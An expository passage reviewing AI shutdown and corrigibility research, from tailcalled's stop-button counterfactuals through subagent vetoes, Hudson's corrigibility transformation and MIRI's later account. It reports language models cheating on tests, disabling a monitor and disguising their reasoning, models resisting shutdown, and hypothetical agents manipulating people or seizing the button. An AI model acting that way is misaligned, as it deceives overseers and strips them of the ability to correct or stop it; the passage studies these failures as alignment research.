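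The argument starts from the revised formula, which averages B_s and V_f over the distributions S and F. The designers draw each way of behaving from S or F without regard to what the AI does, so in training, people's wishes can match the AI's actions only by chance.

tailcalled's example is an AI that chooses the food for a meetup. A single press is not enough control here, because people want the AI to keep adjusting, for instance by not ordering food that some of them find unethical. The same method would work as follows. Each training episode begins by picking a food at random, perhaps pizza, chili con carne or a vegetable stir-fry. The simulated people then talk spontaneously about wanting that food and give random reasons. The AI scores well if they end up eating it. What people say is its only evidence about which food the episode rewards, so it listens to them and has no reason to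 change their minds.

Real people object to a dish just after the AI has suggested it, not at random moments. The AI can treat one such objection as a coincidence, but if this keeps happening, a much better explanation is that people are reacting to its suggestions. The AI respected what people said only because it was evidence about the hidden food. If its own suggestions cause what people say, their words no longer provide that evidence, and the AI has no reason to respect them.

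The earlier reply was that the AI would learn an exception and keep treating people's remarks as independent of its behaviour. tailcalled now thought this exception would only be a bias that enough evidence could overcome. The amount of evidence needed depends on how heavily training penalises the AI for giving up the exception, and that penalty is very light.

Suppose, for illustration, that in training one suggestion in ten happens to come just before an objection to it. Five such coincidences in a row will then occur about once in 100,000 tries, so an AI that stops listening to objections after five in a row loses almost nothing in training. In real life, where people object because of what the AI suggests, five objections in a row could occur in one conversation.

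tailcalled drew a general rule from this. When designers train an AI on an average over many possibilities, what actually happens must have the same statistical properties as those possibilities. If reality looks like an astronomical coincidence by the standards of training, the AI can behave in a completely different way there at almost no cost to its training score.

The stop button may avoid the problem because it needs only one bit of information, yes or no. The AI should shut down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, even if that person then changes their mind, so a long run of reactions never builds up. tailcalled thought this was probably fine "under some conditions". With continuous control, or several bits of information, the method gets exponentially worse.

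The version of the post on GreaterWrong includes two repairs that tailcalled had considered and rejected. One was to score the AI on the worst of the imagined cases instead of the average, but the worst cases would probably be extreme and unhelpful. The other was to make the imagined people more realistic. Real people react to what the AI does, so realistic timing would give the AI some control over their wishes, which tailcalled called "an absolute no-go". Even so, tailcalled believed that the counterfactuals would be critical to corrigibility, but that at least one unrelated piece was missing.

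### Two attempted repairs

In a comment under *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled tried to fix the second of these ideas with myopia, which here means improving a policy while deliberately ignoring some of its effects. The designers would run a policy π in simulation to see how people react. They would then alter those reactions as little as possible to get one version, s(π), in which people try to stop the AI, and another, f(π), in which they don't. The imagined people would now object at realistic moments.

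To keep the AI from exploiting this, tailcalled separates the policy that training is improving, x, from the policy that people are reacting to, y:

u(x, y) = B(x)_{s(y)} + V(x)_{f(y)}

(The comment also prints x in the subscripts, but its explanation requires y.) Training adjusts x while treating people's reactions to y as given, so it never rewards a policy for changing those reactions. Then y takes the new value of x, and the process repeats. It settles on a policy π if no other policy p would do better against people's reactions to π, so u(π, π) = max_p u(p, π).

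It may never settle. An adjustment that looks like an improvement against the old reactions can make the policy worse once people react to the new one, and the process might go back and forth for ever. tailcalled doubted that anyone could prove much about it, and considered maximising a different quantity:

u*(π) = u(π, π) − max_p u(p, π)

This difference can never be more than zero, and it equals zero exactly when the process could settle on π. But using it means that training also works through people's reactions, which myopia was meant to prevent. The subtraction is supposed to cancel the benefit of doing so. tailcalled disliked relying on that and said the whole approach might be on the wrong track.

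The other repair dates from January 2022. It combines imposed wishes with wishes that people come to have in the ordinary way. For any condition C, tailcalled defined how far people control the AI in that condition:

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

U = Control(S) + Control(F)

S now stands for the condition that people want to press the button, and F for the condition that they don't. In both conditions, the AI must be stoppable and must do its ordinary work well if nobody stops it.

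The conditions have the advantage of being realistic. To evaluate Control(S), the agent considers the situations in which people would actually come to want a shutdown, through the usual causes. People in those situations already want to press the button, so imposing that wish changes nothing, and B_s is the same as B. Only V_f requires the agent to imagine people wanting something they don't. tailcalled hoped that conditioning would hold people's wishes steady, as the original counterfactuals did, without taking the AI out of distribution. One drawback was that the combination could behave strangely in chaotic systems, where tiny changes have large effects.

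Conditioning also caused the problem in the 2015 coin-toss example, and a similar trick works here. Suppose V is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If people's wishes are independent of the coin, V_f averages 5 in each condition, for a total of 10. Suppose instead that the agent makes people want a shutdown 10% of the time after heads and never after tails. V_f then averages 10 in condition S and about 4.7 in condition F, for a total of about 14.7. The agent has gained by manipulating people's wish to press the button, without changing the coin's odds.

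tailcalled suspected that the conditions might cause trouble by linking the AI's policy to the situations it faces, and found a different example. Suppose the AI seizes control of the stop button and starts mass-producing paperclips in full public view. In condition S people soon want to stop it, as they would in reality. The agent can therefore tell almost at once whether something is holding them back. If they go for the button, it shuts down, and if they don't, it carries on making paperclips. Outrageous behaviour has become a quick way of finding out which case it is in, as in Soares's earlier objection.

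tailcalled thought that condition F would probably deter the agent. In that condition nobody wants to press the button even though an obviously dangerous AI has taken it over, and it is hard to imagine why not. The best explanation tailcalled could think of was something like a black hole swallowing the Earth, which would also be bad for paperclips. So the agent would behave well in order to avoid making such disasters the likeliest explanation for people's calm. This did not seem to tailcalled like sane reasoning, and the note ends by asking for a principled fix.

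## Comparison with utility indifference and with later shutdown designs

In *Stop button*, tailcalled admitted that they may have picked up the idea somewhere and forgotten where. Readers soon suggested possible sources. Someone on Discord said it resembled utility indifference, and a commenter recommended Taylor's design as "quite similar". Another commenter, apparently Koen Holtman, named Armstrong's indifference methods and counterfactual planning, which Holtman (2021) described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*.

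tailcalled found much of the indifference literature too technical to be sure, but gave much the same answer each time. The other designs imagine a change in the AI's values or in the physical world, and this one imagines a change in what people want.

### Where each design cuts the chain

Someone comes to want the AI stopped and reaches for the button, the button goes down, and the AI shuts down. Most of these designs set one step in this causal chain from outside, instead of letting the earlier steps determine it. The agent can't change its score through those earlier steps, so it gains nothing by tampering with them or by keeping them working.

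Armstrong's methods, as tailcalled reads them, change the AI's values and leave the causal chain as it is. Pressing the button gives the AI a new goal and adjusts its utility to compensate for losing the old one. tailcalled thought that changing an AI's utilities over time was confusing and likely to lead to bugs.

The hidden die in Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* breaks the causal chain at the button, so her agent has no reason to stop people from reaching the button or to help them reach it.

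Holtman's design intervenes at a still later stage, when the agent plans. A counterfactual planning agent models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out which action would be best there, and then performs that action in reality. For a stop button, the agent plans for a world in which it keeps working after the button is pressed. Pressing the button changes nothing in that world, so the agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press.

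tailcalled read this as a counterfactual over the physical world, and thought it better than *Stop button* in one respect and worse in two. Holtman's design should have less trouble out of distribution, presumably because its model can leave people reacting to the AI as they really do. But it gives the agent less reason to help people who want to stop it. tailcalled also thought it more exposed to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an agent barred from one bad plan moves on to the closest plan that nobody has barred.

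tailcalled's own cut comes first, before the wish. Everything from the wish onwards works normally and counts towards B_s, which is why this agent clears the way to the button and the others don't.

The commenter who raised counterfactual planning also complained that the post was too vague to implement, even in a toy world. tailcalled replied with a sketch for a gridworld, a small world of squares used to test AI agents. The AI models the person as maximising a reward function, but with a lot of random behaviour so that the person's actual conduct doesn't immediately refute the model. The two counterfactuals replace that function with one that rewards pressing the button or one that penalises it.

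After talking to a colleague at MIRI, Soares concluded that tailcalled's proposal was essentially equivalent to a simpler one that people at MIRI already knew, though he wasn't sure anyone had written it up publicly. In the simpler version, the agent believes that one hidden fact, outside ordinary physics, determines whether it should shut down, and it assumes that its actions can't affect this fact. It doesn't treat the button as evidence about the fact, but when the button is pressed, it acts as if the fact were true.

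tailcalled's agent does regard the button as evidence. It therefore wants a working button, and MIRI's agent doesn't care. Soares thought tailcalled paid for this with a falser and more brittle set of beliefs, since the agent must deny that anything it does can affect whether people press. Everyday life keeps contradicting that belief, whereas it would be hard to observe anything that contradicts a belief about a fact outside physics.

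### Bombs and bets

Fixing whether people want to push the button helps with the more serious of the two problems Taylor described, in which people find the button stuck and resort to bombs. In tailcalled's V_f case nobody wants to push the button, and in the B_s case people push it and it works normally, so the agent's ordinary goal never depends on calming people who have found that the button doesn't work.

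But this depends on what the wish covers. *Stop button* defines it as wanting to press the button. If the AI does something alarming in the V_f simulation, where nobody can want to press the button, people might still cut the power or use the bombs. That would reduce V, so the AI would again have a reason to manipulate them. To prevent this, the designers must make the wish cover every way of trying to stop the AI. That is vaguer than wanting to press a button, and it makes the V_f case even stranger, because nobody in it would try to stop the AI whatever it did.

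Taylor's other problem, that the AI makes bad bets, remains. Soares pointed out that people could take the AI's money by betting with it on whether humans will want to shut it down as soon as it starts acting scary. They would win because the AI expects no connection between its acting scary and humans wanting to shut it down.

The formula makes the AI accept worse bets than this suggests. Suppose someone offers it a bet that wins it a dollar if nobody tries to stop it this week and loses it a thousand dollars if somebody does. In the V_f case, nobody tries to stop it, so it gains a dollar. It loses a thousand dollars in the B_s case, but B depends only on whether it shuts down. The AI therefore takes the bet, and would do so at far worse odds.

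tailcalled's example is more worrying because the bet pays for dangerous behaviour. Someone offers the AI $100,000 if it does a very unsafe thing and doesn't get shut down. (The comment words the bet the other way round, but the AI's eager response only makes sense on this reading.) The AI thinks a shutdown no likelier than before, so it sees easy money. tailcalled suggested combining the proposal with an argument about subagents by John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, but had not thought this through and didn't know how anyone would train a neural network made of subagents.

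### Two subagents with a veto each

Wentworth and David Lorell published a shutdown design built from subagents in January 2024. They thanked Thornley and Sami Petersen for discussions and proposals that contributed to it, and there is no sign that tailcalled's remark influenced it.

They use almost the same two-action model as the 2015 paper. The AI contains two subagents, one with utility function u₁ for normal work and the other with utility function u₂ for shutting down.

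Subagent 1 maximises E[u₁ | do(unpressed), observations]

Subagent 2 maximises E[u₂ | do(pressed), observations]

Both subagents must agree to an action, or the AI takes a default action. The subagents are certain of opposite things about the button, so each thinks it gives up nothing by agreeing that whichever turns out to be right will control the AI afterwards. Both treat the button's state as having no causes, so neither tries to influence it, and the coin-toss trick from the 2015 paper doesn't work on them.

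The main advance concerns how the AI handles successors. The AI's first action must do at least as well as the default under both u₁ and u₂. In the building-site example from 2015, subagent 2 would be certain that the button will be pressed, and would veto machines that ignore it, provided that the default does better under u₂.

A veto alone would not fix tailcalled's formula, because B stays high while the drones keep operating. The fix also needs a u₂ that scores what the rest of the machinery does after a button press. Wentworth and Lorell assume they have one, as Soares and colleagues did in 2015.

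Wentworth and Lorell, like Taylor, cut the causal chain at the button, so they lose what tailcalled gained by cutting it earlier. Neither subagent would object to removing the button, since neither expects that its removal could change the outcome. Wentworth and Lorell also say that the AI doesn't particularly care if its actions happen to kill its operators.

Commenters also found that the AI will bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether people push it, so it loses money much as tailcalled's agent would. One suggested fix was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money on the AI's internal bets, but it was unclear whether this would again give the AI a reason to influence the button.

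The default action is another difficulty, because if the default is to do nothing, subagent 2 may veto everything. Wentworth and Lorell listed this among the remaining problems, and one commenter thought it was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

Another objection was that the button could stop working after the first round. Subagent 1 could propose a successor that pursues u₁ forever unless somebody presses the button in the first round. Subagent 2 would agree because it is certain that somebody will press it then, and the button would have no effect from the second round on. Wentworth and Lorell's extension to longer periods has one subagent for each time at which the first press might come, and one more for the case where nobody ever presses the button.

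One commenter objected that this would require too many subagents. To control an AI in detail, people need to give it many instructions, and each possible sequence of instructions needs its own subagent with its own veto. Twenty yes-or-no instructions give about a million sequences. If each subagent independently had a one in 100,000 chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would have about a one in 36,000 chance of getting past all of them. The commenter allowed that the design plausibly solves the shutdown problem itself. The objection is close to tailcalled's own conclusion of December 2021, that a method which copes with one bit of information gets exponentially worse with more.

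Participants in the same discussion debated, but didn't settle, whether Holtman had already solved the problem in an earlier paper from 2019. A supporter pointed to a simulation in which Holtman's agent could have built successors that resist shutdown, but didn't. One of the two designers replied that before the button is pressed, this agent acts as if it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it should prefer a machine that always makes petrol cars to one that switches to electric cars after a press.

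### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) instead uses a counterfactual about the agent's own response, leaving both people and the button as they are. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and calls a goal corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even with a guarantee that its goal would survive every update sent through the proper channels.

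The method starts by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort on disabling buttons or deceiving people. Hudson then replaces the agent's reward with this:

reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates

reward = Q(s, a₀) if it refuses them

Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action in situation s and refuses updates. The bonus δ can be small. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its ability to earn more later. The reward doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the agent also has no reason to provoke one.

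In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a square where it may receive a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original goal gives 10 points for going straight and refusing, 9 for the detour, and 5 for going straight and accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, going straight and refusing 10, and the detour at most 9.1, so the agent goes straight and accepts.

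Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request. The agent can also know that its behaviour affects people, so Soares's main objection to tailcalled's proposal doesn't apply. However, the reward doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so the designers must make sure that interference always involves at least a slight loss. The extension to successors adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, but Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that do this, and writing that list is much of the problem.

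Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent should disable an unauthorised source of shutdown requests and leave the authorised one alone. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents with ordinary training, rewards for being updated, or hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In the second, the agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given large rewards for updates did about as well overall, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to seek updates.

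A third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. In the first group of runs, the models' only goal was to pass the tests. In the second, Hudson also told them that they could disable the monitor. In the third, the prompt gave the transformed goal instead. The figures are averages over the three models.

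| | Passing the tests | Told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4 to 1.0 per cent is large, but it shows only that models follow a description of a corrigible goal in a prompt, not that training can give them one. None of the three conditions simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so it is hard to know how much the transformation itself contributed. The models also still cheated as often as before. Hudson's method is meant to make an agent accept correction, so someone still has to correct the agent when it cheats.

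### Whether an agent should ever invite shutdown

These designs are all meant to keep the agent from causing a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops that requirement, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. tailcalled's agent would not encourage shutdown unless V gave it a reason to, since it believes nothing it says can make people want to stop it.

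A reward for causing a press encourages the agent to give honest warnings, which would be welcome, but also to do harm on purpose until someone presses the button. The 2015 requirement was meant to rule out the deliberate harm. To get only the warnings, the designers need an agent that cares about the harm.

Thorstad thinks many agents might prefer to stop when asked. People who urgently ask an AI to stop have probably seen some danger, so an agent that cares about the outcome should expect worse results from carrying on. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something but prefers to drop it when told to.

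tailcalled's agent also treats an attempt to stop it as information, but only because of how its training defined the two cases. Thorstad's would listen because people have reasons, and it could go on listening after discovering that they react to its behaviour. That is a real advantage. It is available only if the agent already minds causing a catastrophe, though, and people need a stop button most when it doesn't.

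Thorstad also objects that some shutdown designs reduce performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. His example is Thornley's proposal for agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, and so won't give anything up to stay running longer. In one gridworld with two coins, an agent has two steps to collect them, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. An agent trained on Thornley's principle is equally likely to choose the two-step game or the five-step game, however many coins the longer game offers.

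### MIRI's later account

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later explained what MIRI's researchers learned from their own attempts. They held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. They add that people have worked on the problem far less than on string theory, so it may still have solutions.

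One of the failed ideas has the same fault as the 2015 coin-toss agent. The AI plans as if nobody could ever press the button, so it terrifies its user into pressing after every setback, which lets it plan as if setbacks won't happen. tailcalled's V_f avoids this because, although it also assumes that nobody tries to press the button, it imposes that assumption as an outside intervention, which leaves setbacks as likely as before.

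A more general complaint in the same account does apply to tailcalled's proposal. It is hard to impair an AI's ability to steer towards its goals, just as it is hard to make its probabilities inaccurate. This matters here because tailcalled's agent needs an inaccurate probability about one subject and accurate ones about everything else.

MIRI's researchers now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". They wanted an AI that would update its preferences on one more yes-or-no answer from people, without removing the mechanism that does so or manipulating people into giving convenient answers. They also did not want it to predict where the answers would lead and then ignore people who say they have made a mistake.

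When Raemon (2025) reposted this material on LessWrong as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, some commenters disputed how much anyone could learn from such models. One argued that these models assume an agent with separate beliefs and goals that maximises expected utility, and that the problem is so hard because of this assumption. Another argued that experiments in which language models resisted shutdown had simpler explanations, such as confusion about their instructions.

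A member of Palisade Research, which ran one of those experiments, replied that confusion didn't explain all of the resistance. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 at first resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When a prompt told them to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted 2 per cent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how they should shut down. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it understood the instruction and had a strong reason to disobey.

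Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, would remove that reason by giving the AI no goal except corrigibility, so in tailcalled's terms there would be no V to conflict with the wish to stop. His June 2024 proposal, *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, links to *Stop button*, but that doesn't show that tailcalled influenced it. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, reports that essentially no empirical work had followed.
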